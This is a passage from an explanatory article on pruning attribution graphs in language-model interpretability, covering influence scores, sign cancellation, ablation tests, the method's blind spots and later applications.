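2. Divide each link by the total of all the links into the same node, so that every node's incoming links sum to 1. Call the resulting table A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
3. Add up paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
4. Read each node's influence from the output's row of B. If there are several likely outputs, average their rows, weighted by their probabilities.
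5. Keep the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, then keep the links that account for 98% of what remains.

This usually removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the links. The 80% and 98% thresholds are arbitrary, as Ameisen and colleagues say, and were set by hand to keep the graphs readable. (The published pseudocode multiplies B by the output probabilities on the wrong side, which would give every node an influence of zero. The steps above follow the written description.)

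Suppose feature X has a link of strength 4 to feature M and a link of strength 1 to the output O, and M has a link of strength 3 to O. M has no other input, so its link from X becomes 1. O's two links become 0.25 and 0.75:

| Target | From X | From M | From O |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| O | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

The only path with two links runs from X through M to O, and its strength is 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. No path has more than two links. M's influence on O is therefore 0.75, and X's is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

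If M's activation equals its input, switching M off removes 3 of O's 4 units, or 75%. Switching X off removes the unit it contributes directly to O and also sets M to zero, so O loses all 4 units. In a linear system like this one, adding up paths gives the exact effect.

The calculation is very close to personalised PageRank. Each row of A that isn't all zeros sums to 1, so A is the transition matrix of a walk that starts at the output and steps back from each node to one of its inputs. B counts how often the walk visits each node. Unlike in personalised PageRank, the walk never restarts, so α is effectively 1. The sum is still finite because the graph is a DAG, and every backward walk ends at a prompt token or an error node.

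Damping would make the result worse. With α = 0.85, X's influence would fall from 1 to 0.75 and M's from 0.75 to 0.64, although both still have the same effect on O. A feature whose only path to the output had five links would keep 44% of its score. On the web, damping represents a surfer who gets bored of following links, but the model's computation has no equivalent.

The link weights also differ, because they come from measured strengths instead of an equal split. Dividing by the total distorts the weights less here than in most networks, because a feature's input is the sum of its links. If all the links are positive, a share of 0.75 means that the source supplied three quarters of the input.

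### When two paths cancel

Many links are negative. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, features for basketball raise the score of "basketball" and lower the score of "football". Now suppose X adds 3 units to O directly but M takes 3 away. X still links to M, which has no other input, so switching X off removes both contributions and leaves O unchanged. Switching M off raises O by 3.

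| | X | M |
|---|---|---|
| Change in O when switched off | 0 | +3 |
| Influence, using absolute values | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Influence, with negative links set to zero | 1.0 | 0 |

Taking absolute values gives the top score to the feature whose removal has no effect. Setting negative links to zero, which Ameisen and colleagues mention as an alternative, also gives that feature the top score, and it hides M. Keeping the signs and dividing by the total isn't possible here because the total is zero.

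*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested these choices in a related method, which traces an answer back through the sentences the model wrote before reaching it. When the links kept their signs, repeated sign changes wiped out the influence of important prompt sentences. When the links into a sentence no longer summed to 1, the values exploded and a single irrelevant sentence appeared to matter.

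Absolute values are a sensible choice for pruning. X drives both paths, so dropping it would hide the whole mechanism from someone who wants to understand how the model computed O. The links left after pruning keep their signs, so a reader can see that the two paths oppose each other. But X's influence score doesn't predict what will happen if someone switches X off.

### Switching features off

Ameisen and colleagues tested the scores on 20 prompts by switching off every feature in the original model, one at a time, and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. Influence summed over all paths predicted this change best, followed by direct links to the output and then the feature's activation. This is better evidence than most uses of PageRank have, because the test checks the summed influence against the effect of removing features and compares it with simpler scores.

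They also tested how features influence one another. The rank correlation between the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another and the actual change in the second feature averaged 0.72 over the 20 prompts. Few pairs had a high estimated influence but no effect, or the reverse.

The 0.72 somewhat overstates how accurate the influence scores are. The experiment froze the attention weights, as the graph does, so it could not detect effects that work by changing what the model attends to. Ameisen and colleagues point out that with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph, so only the indirect effects are a real test. They also ignored whether each effect was positive or negative, because the influence scores have no sign.

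When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the corrected copy, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The effects differed more over more layers, especially in size, so the copy predicts distant effects less accurately.

In the case studies, switching off a single feature was often not enough to change the output, so the researchers usually changed a group of similar features together, pushing them to the negative of their normal values or further. In one such experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding 36 and 59. Suppressing the features for the final 6 of 36 changed its answer from 95 to 98, which altered only the last digit. This supports the graph, which shows separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. But suppressing the features for the final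 9 of 59 changed the answer to 91, which has no similarly clear explanation.

Redundancy is a familiar reason to switch features off in groups. Three features in the acronym example respond to the word "digital". If any one of them is enough on its own, switching off only one will change little, even though the path sum divides the credit among all three.

### What the graphs miss

The most serious limit of attribution graphs is that they freeze attention. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this makes the graphs "essentially useless." In one, the model has to choose the year World War II ended from three options and correctly answers B. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the prompt, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because information about the date affects the answer by directing attention to B. Attribution graphs include nearly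 everything else in the model but take the attention weights as given, and those weights are all that TokenRank uses.

Error nodes leave another gap because they have no incoming links, so a backward walk that reaches one stops without an explanation. In a graph for one ordinary prompt, 61% of the influence traced back to the prompt's tokens and 39% to errors. With a simpler transcoder that handles each layer separately, only 37% traced back to the tokens. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were errors, and the graph couldn't show where the model's refusal came from.

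The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. The model may invent a fact about someone because the "can't answer" features stayed inactive, but those features won't appear in the graph.

The transcoder can also change the shape of the graph. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical model whose true workings were known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs. Training it to use few features can encourage this. In the three-node example, such a transcoder might link X directly to O and leave out M. X would keep its influence of 1, but M, which actually supplies three quarters of O's input, would not appear.

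Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. On one prompt, their transcoder reduced a seven-link chain of features about Copenhagen to features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but the model may have used some of the removed steps.

### Later uses

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, reports that several groups have rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. The influence score also helps save computation in larger graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calculates incoming links for only the 7,500 most influential features and updates the scores as the graph grows.

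*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses B to choose which features to edit when a fact stored in a model becomes out of date. It changes only features that survive pruning and are active on the last token of the subject's name. The edited models kept their general abilities after 3,000 such edits, while other methods gradually damaged those abilities. The ranking is only one part of the method, so it may not account for all of this result.

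*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, June 2026) extends attribution graphs to image generators. Its graphs start with about 10,000 nodes because the same feature can be active in many parts of a picture. The method merges these copies by adding up their links, then prunes by path strength with the same 80% and 98% thresholds. Merging can hide cancellation in a different way from taking absolute values. If a feature adds 3 in one part of the picture and subtracts 3 in another, the merged link is zero and the feature may disappear from the graph.

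Mazur and colleagues then changed features and had people judge the resulting images without knowing which had been altered. In one experiment, they tried to overcome the generator's tendency to give an object a particular colour. Changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen for being active at the same time.
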